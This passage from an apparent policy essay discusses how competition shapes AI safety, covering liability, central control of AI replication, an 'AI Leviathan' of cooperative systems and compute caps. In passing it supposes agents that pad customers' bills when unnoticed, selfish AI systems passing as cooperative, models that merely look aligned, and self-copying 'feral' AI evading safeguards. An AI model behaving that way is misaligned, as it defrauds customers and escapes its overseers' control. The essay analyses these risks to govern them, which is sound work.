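Amodei hopes that competition can spread good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few of these conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety practices help a company attract talented staff, and rivals copy them to compete.

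But Amodei accepts that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice just because they want Anthropic to hire them. The method works best for practices that outsiders can see and other companies can adopt with little sacrifice, and much less well for a precaution that halves a company's speed.

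Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence that investors tolerate delays, because it covers one morning's trading and the announcement included much else. Investors might also react differently if a delay made Anthropic lose its lead.

Courts can make harmful behaviour unprofitable when customers can't. In the earlier example, padding a bill increased an agent's growth by 10% if nobody noticed, and customers caught subtle padding 5% of the time. The average gain from going unnoticed is $0.95 \times 10\%$, or 9.5%. To cancel that gain, the agent would have to lose $9.5\%/0.05$, or 190% of its size, each time customers caught it. Customers can cause a loss of at most 100%, by no longer buying, but a court can order the developer to pay more than the agent ever earned.

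Amodei wants to keep developers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough. One reason is that a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its own value. Lo and Zhao also found that heavy penalties can favour models that merely look aligned.

Governments and large buyers could also change the standards that developers compete to meet. Harris's objective criteria and Lo and Zhao's bonus for aligned work are examples. Either could survive competition where buyers suffer the consequences of an agent's mistakes, as hospitals do, but pressure on developers to meet them would have to come from the law where the mistakes harm other people.

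### Controlling who copies the models

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose that people keep central control over how AI systems reproduce. This would directly prevent AI from going feral. It might also be little burden to ordinary businesses, because a company that wants an agent to answer its email doesn't need the agent to start new copies of itself, so competition would put less pressure on this rule than on a limit on research.

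But the three scientists accept that this control would have to be complete. If a safeguard stops all but one in a million copies, and the survivor's line doubles every week, it will have about a million descendants after 20 weeks, provided it can find computers to run them. No authority can recall open-weights models that people have already downloaded. Data centre owners could still refuse to run unregistered agents, so large models are easier to control than small ones that fit on a home computer.

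Hendrycks proposes institutions that would make selfishness a losing strategy. One of his ideas is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperative AI systems strong enough to restrain selfish ones. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a powerful state to keep the peace. Boudry's proposal to use obedient AI to hunt down feral AI is similar but less ambitious.

A group like this would have to survive the competition it was policing. Its members would spend resources on protecting everyone, which in Lo and Zhao's model brings no competitive advantage. Membership would therefore have to bring some private benefit, such as access to data centres closed to outsiders. That would keep cooperative systems competitive, but it would also reward selfish systems for passing as cooperative. The group would need a lot of its own compute, and people would have to be able to control the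 group.

Hendrycks also urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. That would leave less for a Leviathan to police. But it requires the same agreement that competition law, China and the absentees from Paris make difficult, and his proposal doesn't include a way to reach it.

### Aligned models in a growing industry

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch distinguishes changing the agents from changing the process. People could change the agents by giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or change the process by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable.

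If every model were perfectly obedient, the model-level claim would be false, but the industry-level claim could still be true. Obedient models might even speed up the industry's growth, since customers would trust them with more work and developers would need more chips to run them.

Slowing research can also leave the industry's growth intact. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify how AI companies use their compute, and that companies limit the share they use to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. A company could not safely adopt such a cap alone, but audits would let each check that its rivals were complying.

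In one example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. It keeps all its chips, so it has about 2.7 times as much compute for serving customers. If demand is strong enough, the extra revenue pays for more chips. A measure that slows the development of dangerous AI could therefore speed up the industry's accumulation of compute.

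That accumulation would also weaken the cap over time. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's AI capacity, its research compute would return to its old level in about 18 months. To keep research compute down for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total number of chips.
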